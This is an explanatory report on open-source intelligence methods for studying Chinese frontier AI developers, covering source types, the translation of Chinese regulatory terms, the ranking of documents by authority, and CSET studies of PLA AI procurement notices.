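# Open-source intelligence methods for tracking Chinese frontier AI developers

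## What analysts want to know about Chinese AI developers

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) answers an intelligence question using material that anyone may lawfully read, buy or download. Analysts outside China use it to follow China's frontier developers, the companies and laboratories that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability in the country. The official US definition comes from *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026*, issued by ODNI, the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies. It defines OSINT as intelligence "derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information" that addresses a specific priority or gap. This includes paid sources such as satellite images and company databases, but excludes intercepted messages, informants and stolen files. Anyone who doubts an OSINT finding can therefore open the same tender or test the same model,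 whereas outsiders cannot recheck an intercept.

American open-source intelligence (OSINT) goes back to the Foreign Broadcast Information Service of 1941. According to *The IC's New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right*, a commentary from the think tank CSIS, US intelligence agencies long used OSINT largely to translate the foreign press and to draw insights from grey literature, meaning reports and papers published outside commercial channels. Much of the work on Chinese AI still consists of translating the press and studying grey literature.

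OSINT is unrelated to open-source software, which is code that anyone may read and reuse. The two are easy to confuse here because many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which the public can download. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* explains that developers of such models share the parameters (the numbers set during training) but withhold the training code and data. Outsiders can run and test these models but cannot recreate them.

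### The developers

Dozens of companies build competitive models in China, while the American frontier is largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) gives the large number of Chinese competitors as one reason even seasoned China watchers are so often surprised.

DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund and was little known until its models wiped about $1 trillion off US technology shares in early 2025. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into a first funding round of about 51 billion in June 2026, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, and a second round in the autumn reportedly raised another 105.5 billion. Its revenue was much smaller, at about 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, according to a report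 from The Information cited in 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*.

Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. According to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026), Yang Zhilin, who had worked at Meta and Google, co-founded the company in early 2023, and it released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Demand then exceeded the company's computing power, and it temporarily stopped taking new subscribers. It has filed confidentially to list its shares in Hong Kong. *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026) gives the first quarter of 2027 as the target.

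Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, is a spin-off from Tsinghua University with revenue of 954 million yuan in the first half of 2026. In late November it released GLM-5.4 to subscribers of its coding service. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reports that the model adds the ability to interpret images. MiniMax is already listed in Hong Kong. *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4* (刘, 2026) reports that the company released M4, which has 2.74 trillion parameters, on 3 December. Three days later MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the model 50 out of 100 and blamed a shortage of computing power, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026).

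Alibaba and ByteDance are far larger companies for which models are one business among many. Alibaba's Qwen team publishes widely used open-weight models, and Tencent's technology news service reported in August 2026 that the team had opened Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, builds its models in a division named Seed. ByteDance raised its 2026 capital spending by at least 25%, with a proportionally larger budget for Chinese chips, according to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). The company says little about its models. *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (王, 2026) called it a rare disclosure when Zhu Wenjia, a ByteDance manager responsible for post-training, described the company's methods in December 2026. Zhu said Seed had decided against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. *字节跳动回应国产芯片采用进度*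 (吕, 2026) adds that Seed's managers see a clear gap between themselves and OpenAI or Anthropic.

Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun and Baichuan also maintain model families, and some of the newer entrants are not conventional technology laboratories. Meituan, a food delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, trained on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerator chips. An analyst tracking only AI start-ups and university spin-offs would have missed it.

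### The questions

Investors, rival developers and officials who write export controls mostly start by asking how capable Chinese models are now. Moonshot said that K3 outperformed every rival except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and MiniMax places M4 at the frontier of Chinese and open-source models on most of the tasks it observed. Each company chose its own tests, so someone else has to test the models. Analysts often express the result as a capability lag, the number of months between a US model reaching a level of performance and the first Chinese model matching it. Tests of open-weight models can understate a company's capabilities if its best models are closed. MERICS found in 2025 that many Chinese companies opened slightly older models and kept their most advanced ones closed.

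Predicting how capable the models will be in six to twelve months is harder than assessing them now, but often more useful, since a new rule on chip exports takes time to affect model development. The evidence is mostly about plans. According to 吕 (2026), in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*, Zhipu's managers expected to release GLM-5.5 in December with about 3 trillion parameters, roughly four times as many as their current base model. ByteDance has reportedly considered an even larger model, as the title of TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) indicates. However, parameter count is a weak guide to capability, and companies sometimes drop plans.

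Analysts also want to know what resources a developer has, including how many chips it can use, how much money it has and who works for it. Statements about resources need careful reading. In the same week that DeepSeek's enormous second funding round became official, *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quoted DeepSeek's founder as saying "We simply can't afford to train the largest models". This may be true if he was comparing DeepSeek's budget with American ones, but a founder who is raising money also has a reason to stress what he lacks.

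Finally, analysts want to know who uses the models. Gul notes that Xiaomi's MiMo series processed nearly a fifth of the text passing through OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, within twelve months of the series' 2025 launch. That figure covers only developers who buy through one marketplace, so it reveals very little about use in Chinese offices. For government use, analysts can consult official documents. One guide, translated by CSET, urges Chinese governments to apply AI models to paperwork, surveillance and predicting natural disasters. It shows what officials want but doesn't establish that anyone has complied. Use by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is the most sensitive case, and the best public evidence of it is usually the procurement notices that military buyers publish.

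### Inputs, activity and outputs

The evidence for these questions falls into three groups. Inputs are the chips, money and people a developer needs to train a model, and they limit what the developer could do next. Activity is the record that the work leaves in papers, patents, tenders and official registrations, and it is the best guide to what a company is working on and for whom. Outputs are the models themselves, which analysts can test to establish what a developer can do today.

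These inputs also become public at different speeds. DeepSeek's second funding round, for example, opened in mid-July 2026. By early October news outlets were reporting a round of at least $12 billion and perhaps $15 billion (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*), and by the end of the month they were reporting 105.5 billion yuan. The company register changed only on 17 November, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地*, and the press noticed within two days. The register change came four months after the fundraising began and about six weeks after the first good rumours.

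The register listed 31 investors, who hold their stakes through a partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, that owns 17.265% of DeepSeek. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* points out that the register did not give the amount raised. A careless reader could still infer a misleading total from the filing, which puts Tencent's contribution at about 329 million yuan for 9.57% of the partnership. That implies total contributions of about 3.4 billion yuan, roughly a thirtieth of the 105.5 billion reported in the press. The press figure fits the rest of the evidence far better, because a 17.265% stake is worth about 106 billion yuan at the reported valuation of 615.5 billion. But this check confirms only the ratio between the reported amount and the reported valuation, so it would not reveal an error if journalists had both wrong in the same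 proportion.

Control is just as easy to misread. The partnership is only the vehicle for outside money, and its investors have no votes. The new investors include the state-owned China Mobile and China Telecom, and the share held by a company that Liang controls fell from 83.33% to 0.0001%, but neither change shows that the founder is handing control to the state.

How soon analysts learn about a training run depends a good deal on whether the developer wants publicity. Companies that train on chips of doubtful legality do not livestream the work, but in late November China Telecom livestreamed the training of one of its models for three days, showing the status of more than 8,000 Huawei chips. Chi and Xu reported this in the *Global Times*, a state newspaper with an obvious interest in the success of Chinese hardware.

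In the table, delay means the time between an event and its first public trace. Patent law sets the 18-month delay, and securities rules give listed companies two months to publish half-year results. The other figures are rough and vary from case to case.

| Source | Typical delay | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company registers and accounts (input) | Days after a filing; for listed companies, up to two months after a half-year ends | Owners, stakes, revenue | Private terms; which chips the money bought |
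| Satellite images (input) | Days to weeks | Size of a data centre, its power and cooling equipment | The chips inside and whose models they train |
| Career records (input) | Months, irregularly | Where researchers studied and worked | What they are working on now |
| Tenders and award notices (activity) | Days for a tender; weeks or months for an award | Who is buying what, and often the price | Unpublished purchases; whether the buyer uses the product |
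| Registers of AI services (activity) | Weeks to months | Which services have official clearance | How good they are; models for internal use |
| Research papers (activity) | Weeks to a year or more | Methods and collaborators | Whatever the company prefers to keep secret |
| Patents (activity) | Usually 18 months after filing | Inventors and the methods they claim | Whether anyone uses the invention |
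| Released models (output) | None after release; months after training began | Performance on tests that outsiders choose | Unreleased models; the full cost of development |

An analyst working in December 2026 can thus test a model released this week, read a register entry about money that DeepSeek began raising in July, and search patent applications that mostly date from mid-2025 or earlier. A common mistake is to treat all three as if they described the same moment. If a company changed direction in the spring, the patent applications will still describe plans that its latest model no longer follows.

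### Who does the work

The most prominent practitioner is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. It began in January 2019 with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency. According to CSET, a later agreement with the foundation, still its main funder, raised the total above $100 million. CSET describes its purpose as giving policymakers analysis of emerging technologies and their security implications. CSET's *Reports* lists studies of chip smuggling and translations of Chinese official documents, including a press release rejecting American accusations of distillation. CSET also runs the Emerging Technology Observatory, a set of free online tools for searching data on research, companies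 and policy.

The foundation files its CSET grant under potential risks from advanced AI. This probably affects which questions get staff and money more than it affects the answers, since readers can check a CSET translation against the Chinese original. The same foundation has supported Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the computing power behind models and collects data on chips and data centres. OpenAI, which is part of the industry Epoch measures, paid for Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark. When CSET and Epoch both treat computing power as central, they may agree partly because they share a funder that already held that view.

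MERICS, the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, gets its core funding from Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, and writes for European governments. Its study of Chinese self-reliance therefore discusses what Europe might copy. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit funded by government and foundation grants, uses trade and company records to trace smuggling and sanctions evasion. Its investigators look for violations, so their cases are a poor sample of ordinary Chinese companies.

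Trivium China sells policy analysis to businesses and investors, who want to know early what Beijing will do and may mind a late prediction more than a wrong one. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, depends on its audience and sponsors and has to hold their interest. Smaller newsletters can now follow many stories. Peng's weekly digest tracked 132 in the first full week of October, 68 of them in Chinese. An AI agent compiles and drafts most of the digest, and Peng checks and edits it.

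Governments test models themselves. Britain does so through its AI Security Institute. The main American evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls on chips for China and so has a stake in the results.

Commercial firms supply much of the raw data. SemiAnalysis sells research on chips and data centres to investors and the industry, and developers borrow its numbers. MiniMax did so in December when it announced that M4 on a Huawei chip delivered three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300. Because both the model and the chip differ, the result doesn't show how the two chips compare. In China, Tianyancha and Qichacha repackage the state company register for paying users. One report on DeepSeek's new investors cited Tianyancha and another cited Qichacha, but the reports don't corroborate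 each other because both services copied the same filing.

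## Collecting and translating Chinese documents

Much of the evidence about Chinese AI never appears in English. CSET found that researchers in China's security forces published 93% of their public AI work in Chinese, so a search limited to English-language journals would have missed nearly all of it. *Introducing Scout*, an announcement from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), points out that many leading Chinese technology news outlets are virtually unknown abroad, which leaves most foreigners unsure where to look.

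An analyst first turns the question into signs that would show up in public, chooses the types of source where they would appear, and writes a list of Chinese search terms. The analyst then collects the documents, saves dated copies, translates them, judges how much authority each one has, and checks the claim against other evidence. In practice these steps overlap. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) describe a monitoring system they built at CSET and call the idea of running such a system on assumptions fixed in advance a "fantasy".

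### From a question to search terms

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a Chinese company needs the government's permission to launch a chatbot. If so, the regulations should require approval before launch, officials should be testing models, and some launches should be delayed. If companies only have to register, the regulations should let them launch first, and officials would have little reason to test models. The analyst can therefore look to the regulations for the deadline, Chinese lawyers for the procedure, and company announcements for any delays.

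Hannas and colleagues drew up long lists of signs for the much vaguer question of whether China is moving towards broadly capable AI. The signs include new buildings, larger budgets, suspicious purchases, the disappearance of well-known researchers from public view, and an increase in the breeding of laboratory primates. Many of these would also accompany ordinary growth. A sign is useful only if it is more likely under one answer than the other, and the lists include no estimates of these likelihoods.

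Search terms need as much care as the signs do, because a dictionary translation is often not the word that Chinese engineers use. The pilot's bilingual keyword list, presented as a first attempt, contains several mistakes. It translates "architecture search", a method of designing neural networks, as 建筑搜索, which refers to the architecture of buildings. "Intelligence explosion" becomes 知识爆炸, or "knowledge explosion". RSI, which in AI stands for recursive self-improvement, is translated as "relative strength index", a measure used in stock trading. Other terms are correct but far too common, such as 参数 (parameter), which appears in any engineering document. The list also lacks 大模型 (large model), the everyday Chinese word for systems like DeepSeek's. Reading the first few dozen results for each term would have exposed most of these problems.

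Analysts judge a search by its precision, the share of retrieved records that are relevant, and its recall, the share of relevant records that it retrieves. Adding a second required term usually raises precision and lowers recall. *Using Machine Learning to Fill Gaps in Chinese AI Market Data* (Arnold, Boisson and colleagues, 2021) paired every AI term on one list with every investment term on another, ran the pairs through Google and Baidu, and kept the first 200 documents that contained both terms. This removed a lot of irrelevant text, but also any article that discussed an AI company without mentioning investment.

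Each company needs separate entries for its registered name, brand, subsidiaries and usual abbreviations. In the same study, seven records turned out to refer to the insurer Ping An and its units.

### Collecting and archiving

Analysts should collect a document from whoever issued it, because Chinese websites repost one another's articles freely. Knowing who owns a news outlet also helps. ETO's *Documentation* for Scout, a tool that summarises Chinese technology writing in English, lists 13 sources with a note on each. *S&T Daily* is published under the Ministry of Science and Technology, while 36Kr is a listed company whose intended readers include the companies and local governments it writes about.

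Pages can change or disappear, so the analyst should first save a dated copy. CSET's translations link to a permanent copy of the Chinese text as well as the live page, and Scout links to the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. The analyst should also record the Chinese title, the issuer, any official document number and the time of capture.

Analysts should also distinguish the dates on which a document was issued, uploaded, brought into force and translated. According to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), CSET's translation of a national standard for generative AI services, Chinese authorities issued the standard on 25 April 2025, uploaded it on 30 June and brought it into force on 1 November. The translation is dated 28 May 2026, so an analyst who used that date for the policy would place it 13 months too late. File names sometimes help establish these dates. The standard's file name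 is a count of nanoseconds since the start of 1970, which converts to 12:22 pm in Beijing on 30 June 2025.

Sometimes researchers can't save a document because they can't find a public copy. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* of November 2025 covers an April 2024 draft standard on training data. China had issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET still hadn't found the full text publicly available. Foreign access to Chinese databases has also narrowed, which makes copies saved earlier more valuable.

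### What translation changes

The chatbot question depends largely on one word, 备案 (*bèi'àn*), which means putting something on file with an authority. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) gives the relevant rules in English. Article 17 requires services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and complete a "filing". Article 23 deals separately with "administrative permits" that other laws may require. The drafters therefore had a word for permits and did not use it in Article 17. Translating 备案 as "approval" or "licence" removes that distinction.

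But readers can't tell from the word "filing" how officials behave, and two leading scholars interpreted the practice in opposite ways. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies now merely had to register. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them, much as they would with a licence. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise compared official documents and Chinese legal commentary with interviews with several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, and found that the word covered two procedures. The older algorithm filing was largely a formality, but for public-facing generative models officials tested the product before launch, sometimes over several rounds. "Filing" is still the right translation, but it needs a note that the procedure for generative models worked much like a licence in 2024. The note should include the date because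 the lawyers also said that the procedures kept changing.

安全 (*ānquán*) is hard to translate because it means both safety (avoiding accidents) and security (preventing attack or abuse). The national standard's own English title uses "security". CSET mostly chose "safety" and explained why in a footnote, whereas ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* kept "security" for simplicity. Both choices are defensible, but someone counting Chinese documents on AI "safety" could easily include what are partly censorship rules. For example, one of the standard's rules bars developers from using a data source if more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy".

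通用人工智能 is the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which English speakers tend to associate with human-level machines. Hannas and colleagues prefer to translate it as "general AI". They argue that the Chinese adjective 通用 (general) describes the whole phrase "artificial intelligence", with no necessary link to human intelligence. A city that announces a plan for 通用人工智能 may therefore only want more versatile software. The warning is reasonable, but word order isn't enough to establish what the city means, so the analyst still has to check how the plan defines its goal. Hannas and colleagues themselves use "AGI" in the looser sense throughout their case studies.

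Official English versions do not eliminate translation problems. China Focus' *What's Lost in Translation?* describes translation in the Chinese context as inherently political and says it is unsurprising that the Chinese and English versions of a foreign-policy statement differ. When they do, the Chinese text is the one to analyse.

Human translators mostly add context. An outside company, Etcetera Language Group, translated the generative AI standard, and Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, edited it. Murphy previously worked at the CIA for 14 years, according to CSET. The translation's notes refer to an earlier draft and explain that 境外, translated as "foreign", also covers Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, so text from a Hong Kong newspaper is "foreign" training data under the standard. Readers of an unedited translation would have to find this out themselves. Another English version of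 the generative AI rules, *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), on the law firm Sidley's website, runs the clauses of Article 1 together into an ungrammatical sentence.

Language models now write many of the first drafts. For Scout, a model drafts the summaries, an editor corrects them against the original article, and a second editor reviews the result. ETO still advises users to cite the original articles rather than the summaries. English-language databases also need checking. AGORA marks its summary of the generative AI rules as machine-generated and awaiting review, and its entry gives the proposal date as July 2024, a year after the rules were enacted.

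In ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, a professional translator complained that ChatGPT's translations were often very rough. Models have improved a great deal since, but errors can be harder to notice in a smooth translation than in a clumsy one. Large numbers are a common source of error because Chinese counts them in units of 万 (ten thousand) and 亿 (a hundred million). For example, DeepSeek's second funding round of 105.5 billion yuan is written as 1055亿, which a careless translation can inflate tenfold. A quick check is to compare every name, number, date and negative with the Chinese original.

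*Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2025) offers a better approach for larger jobs. Human annotators labelled policy directives from China's central government with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.86, meaning they achieved 86% of the agreement possible beyond chance. The team then ran several language models on the same classification task. If the annotators had disagreed about how to classify the directives, there would be no reliable way to tell whether a model had got one wrong.

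### Ranking documents by authority

China's formal hierarchy starts with the National People's Congress, which passes laws. Ahrens (2013) describes the State Council, the highest administrative body, as formally overseeing all policymaking. Ministries issue their own rules and many notices and opinions. Brookings' *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents* explains that the notices and opinions fall outside the Legislation Law, although people generally consider them binding. A ministry notice can therefore greatly affect a company even though it is not law.

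The ranking depends on both a document's legal standing and its author's access to the facts. A founder has no authority over national policy, but knows far more than the State Council about why their company chose a particular training method.

| Document | Good evidence of | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| State Council plan | What the central government wants | Whether anyone paid for the goals or met them |
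| Ministry notice | What the ministry tells companies or local officials to do, and by when | Whether they complied |
| State-media commentary | Which arguments official editors want to promote | That leaders have made a decision |
| Company press release | What the company claimed, and on what date | Results on tests that the company did not choose |
| Founder's interview | The founder's stated reasons and priorities | Budgets or chip counts that nobody else can confirm |

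Interviews are most useful when the speaker had little to gain from the answer, which is one reason analysts went back to Liang Wenfeng's early interviews after DeepSeek became famous. CSIS, which also translates Chinese documents, considers who wrote and published a text, whether it gives the official line or a new argument, and whether someone intended it as a signal. A professor's new argument may be more interesting than a restatement of the official line, but nobody is obliged to follow it.

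It is easy to mistake the legal status of a Chinese document. In March 2024 a group of legal scholars published an "Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China" with numbered articles. The source note in CSET's translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), traces the text to the WeChat account of a university institute in Shanghai, but CSET introduces it as "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law", which a hurried reader could take for a government bill. The Global Times wrote that the scholars' proposal could shape the forthcoming law. Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *China x AI Reference list*, state that this draft and a rival one are unofficial, and that the legislature's latest plan did not include drafting an AI law in 2025. Trivium had described an earlier scholars' draft as unofficial too, under the headline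 *An artificial artificial intelligence law* (2023).

### Announced aims and completed work

Even the most authoritative document may describe something that doesn't exist yet. CSET counted 1,741 Chinese government guidance funds, which invest in industry much as private equity does, with plans to deploy $1.6 trillion. That figure is a target, so it would be wrong to report it as money China had spent.

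Chinese verbs often show which stage a project has reached. 拟 means "plan to", 力争 "strive to", 开工 "begin construction", 建成 "complete construction" and 投运 "begin operating". English summaries tend to translate all of these as "China is building". In May 2021, for instance, an AI computing centre in Wuhan began operating. In the same month, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced plans for a "general AI platform" in the city. Only the computing centre was evidence of usable capacity.

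The last step is to look for evidence with a different origin. For a press release about a data centre, that could be a tender for the cooling equipment or a satellite image of the site.

### Finding AI companies in Chinese web text

Commercial databases label companies by industry, so researchers can use them to avoid much of this work. Arnold and colleagues tested how much those labels miss. They worked with Amplyfi, a machine-learning company, to assemble 235,000 Chinese documents, mostly from 2017 to 2020. About 110,000 came from 36Kr and the rest from the paired keyword searches.

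A first model picked out names of organisations. In one test on unfamiliar text, it marked 15,832 names of people, places and organisations, of which 13,795 were correct, a precision of 87.1%. The text contained 15,759 such names, so recall was 87.5%. For organisations alone, which the study needed, precision was 61% and recall 71%. The overall figures were higher because most of the names were people's.

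The first model found more than 700,000 apparent organisations in the collection. For each sentence that contained both an organisation and an AI keyword, a second model then classified the organisation as involved in AI or not. This left about 30,000 names. The team checked 100 of the accepted sentences by hand, and 64 concerned Chinese organisations involved in AI.

Chinese-speaking reviewers examined 3,156 of the more promising names and found 888 distinct companies. They looked up each one in Crunchbase, an American database, and PEData, a Chinese one. At least one of the two listed 857 of the companies (97%), but only 184 (21%) had a label or description that mentioned AI. To check whether the other 704 belonged, the team sampled 40 at random and judged that 28 (70%) had meaningful AI activity.

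At that rate, the databases missed about 490 AI companies in the sample. A footnote in the study gives 550, based on a rate of 79%, which doesn't match the 28 out of 40 in the main text. This discrepancy matters less than the small size of the check, which covered only 40 companies and so has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points either way. If all 184 labelled companies were in fact AI companies, the databases missed about 73% of the AI companies in the sample, slightly less than the headline figure of 79%.

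The comparison also put the databases at a disadvantage. Reviewers searched the database descriptions only for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" and the Chinese equivalents, whereas the web search used 123 AI keywords. A company that a database described only as working on computer vision would therefore count as missed. The study's definition of an AI company was also broad enough to include a maker of televisions with voice control. Its cut-offs were somewhat arbitrary, and its sample may have been biased.

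The main finding is probably still right despite these problems, because the gap is so large. The finding matters less for tracking DeepSeek or Moonshot, which any database would label as AI companies, than for tracking a company like Meituan, whose main business is something else. One of the unlabelled companies in the sample, Dada-JD Daojia, was a delivery business. CSET has since combined keywords with trained models to sort procurement contracts, and it worked with Amplyfi again on *China's AI Workforce*, which classified 6.8 million Chinese job postings. A current language model could replace both of the 2021 models, but people would still have to label a sample to measure its error rate.

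### A pilot for continuous monitoring

A study like this one describes a single period, but Hannas and colleagues wanted a standing system, which they called a watchboard, to warn of Chinese progress towards general AI as it happened. They started a database with about 30 organisations, then added speakers at AGI conferences, researchers at institutes for brain-inspired AI, and people who had published papers in Chinese journals. They planned to search this database, the web, news feeds and a large collection of scholarly papers periodically for 100 to 200 keywords, and to alert human analysts to new matches.

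The authors reported one success and one failure. The success concerned Xiamen University, which an earlier survey of AGI projects had dropped. Searches in 2021 found a revived AI institute there, along with 93 papers that its researchers had written with Tencent and 46 with Huawei. The authors inferred that the university was moving back towards AGI. The evidence is weak because joint papers with large technology companies may have nothing to do with AGI, and the authors admitted that they did not find a "hot" programme.

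The authors failed to notice Wuhan's growth as a centre of AI research until 2021, although there were signs of it in their own data. A school at Wuhan University ranked first among Chinese institutions for AI papers in Chinese journals in 2015 and second in 2020. While compiling research grants in 2020, the authors also found two awards to scientists at another Wuhan university, worth $10.2 million and $2.8 million. The average grant in that data was about $115,000, and they excluded both awards from their totals as outliers. Excluding outliers is normal when estimating an average, but a system meant to detect unusual events should send them to a person for review.

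Two cases picked by the authors cannot show how well the system works. Measuring that would require a record of every alert, including the false ones, and a list of important events compiled by someone else. In 2022 the system was not yet fully operational. The authors proposed a team of 11 to run it, including six linguists, and wrote that no American intelligence agency was suited to own it.

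## Procurement tenders and contract awards

Chinese government departments, state-owned companies and many military units publish a notice when they want to buy something, and usually another when they have chosen a supplier. These notices have an advantage over company press releases as evidence of who wants to use Chinese AI models, because the buyer writes them to get a working product and gains little by flattering the supplier.

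### From request to award

A purchase can become public before the buyer invites bids, because some buyers first publish a request for comments, which lets suppliers object to the draft requirements. The buyer then issues a request for proposal (RFP), which sets out what the product must do, the deadline and often the budget. The buyer compares the bids and announces a winner. A buyer who decides that only one supplier can do the job skips the competition and publishes a sole-source announcement.

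*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, CSET, 2025) examines PLA award notices. Most were winning bid announcements (中标公示), and the rest were sole-source announcements (单一来源采购公告). Every notice describes the purchase and names the winner, and about three-quarters give the price. The notices contain much less technical detail than RFPs, so an analyst who wants to know exactly what a unit ordered and who won the contract has to find both documents for the same project.

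| Document | What it usually reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Request for comments | Draft requirements | Whether the purchase will go ahead |
| RFP | Required functions, deadline, often the budget; sometimes a named model or chip | Who will supply it, if anyone |
| Winning bid announcement | Winner, up to three bidders, often the price | Most of the specification; delivery and use |
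| Sole-source announcement | Chosen supplier, often the price | Whether another company could have done the job; delivery and use |

Military buyers also omit details on purpose, and many of their notice titles replace the name of a weapon or programme with the character 某 ("a certain") or the letters XX. Award notices labelled 公示 ("public display") may be provisional, because Chinese buyers generally use the term for decisions that rivals can still challenge.

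### The 2021 study

CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, was an early attempt to measure military AI purchases from these notices. It started with more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020, analysed 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, and identified 273 suppliers. Most were private technology companies founded after 2010, and US export controls and sanctions covered only 8% of the 273.

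The study put AI at about 1.9% of the public PLA contracts awarded between April and November 2020. Dividing 343 by 66,000 gives only 0.5%, but the two figures aren't comparable because the 66,000 records also cover state-owned companies and other months. The study estimated that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, and described this figure as a minimum. The contract data is on GitHub, where anyone can check how the study classified purchases.

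### Sorting the award notices

McFaul and colleagues covered a longer period, from January 2023 to December 2024, and used a language model for much of the reading. In one contract from their data, the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering won $5.1 million for a project titled 某大数据构建与聚合应用信息系统建设, roughly "construction of a certain big-data aggregation and application information system".

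The team first searched for notices containing any of several hundred Chinese terms, such as 神经网络 (neural network) and 蜂群 (swarm). None of these terms appears in the Nanjing title, so the match must have come from elsewhere in the notice.

The team then compared each title with two more keyword lists, one for AI-related projects and one for everything else. The Nanjing title matches both, since 大数据 (big data) is on the AI list and 建设 (construction) is on the other. The team does not explain which list takes priority in such cases.

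OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini separately classified each notice using a written definition of an AI-related purchase. If its classification matched the result of the title test, the team accepted it. Otherwise, a person read the notice and decided.

For each AI-related notice, the same model extracted the project title, the price, the winner, the other bidders and their bids. The researchers checked some of this work by hand and described it as accurate, but gave no error rate.

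Finally, the team credited contracts won by subsidiaries to their parent organisations. The Nanjing institute belongs to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence company, so its five contracts count towards CETC's total of 90. This step reduced the number of organisations with at least two contracts from 439 to 338.

The title test is probably the weakest part of the method. The AI list includes 数据 (data), 软件 (software) and 服务器 (server), which could appear in the title of almost any computer purchase. It also includes the character 模, which the study translates as "module" but which also occurs in 规模 (scale) and 模具 (mould). The other list has the opposite problem because it includes 电 (electricity), which also occurs in 电磁 (electromagnetic), and 室 (room), which is part of 实验室 (laboratory).

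A person would usually catch these mistakes when the language model and the title test gave different results. But if the model wrongly accepted an ordinary database contract with "data" in its title, the contract would also pass the title test and nobody would review it. Such errors are harder to identify because the definition includes data collection and processing, as well as any hardware that "may incorporate or enable" AI.

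### What the awards show

The sorting produced 2,857 AI-related award notices and 1,560 winning organisations. McFaul and colleagues looked up the websites and registration records of the 338 organisations with at least two contracts, and divided them into three groups. One group, "nontraditional vendors", consists of companies that report no state ownership.

| Supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average disclosed value |
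|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

(The count of state-owned companies comes from subtraction, and their number of contracts is an estimate based on the average value and the share of notices without a price.)

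Nontraditional vendors won the most contracts but only about 26% of the disclosed money, while state-owned companies won about 63%. Of the 15 organisations with the most contracts, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties.

Across the whole dataset, 2,090 notices listed a contract value, for a total of $535.5 million and an average of about $256,000. If the other 767 contracts had the same average value, the total would be about $730 million, but buyers may be more likely to withhold the price of a large or sensitive contract. Both totals are tiny compared with China's military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year.

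The 2021 study's $1.6 billion a year was an estimate of total spending, while the $535.5 million is only the sum of published prices, so the lower figure doesn't show that spending fell. The studies also cover different lengths of time and select contracts differently, so the increase from 343 contracts to 2,857 doesn't mean that purchases grew eightfold.

McFaul and colleagues conclude that newer companies and civilian universities play a substantial role in supplying military AI. This is convincing for the purchases that the PLA publishes. Three-quarters of the organisations with two to nine contracts were nontraditional vendors. More than 1,200 winners had only one contract and were not classified, but most of them were probably nontraditional vendors too.

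It is much less clear that the finding applies to military AI as a whole. Small experimental projects suit open tenders, but the PLA has usually given major weapons contracts to state-owned companies without open competition. A company that wins a public tender may also gain access to invitation-only contracts that never appear in the data. Published awards therefore probably overstate newcomers' share of all military AI work, though outsiders cannot tell by how much.

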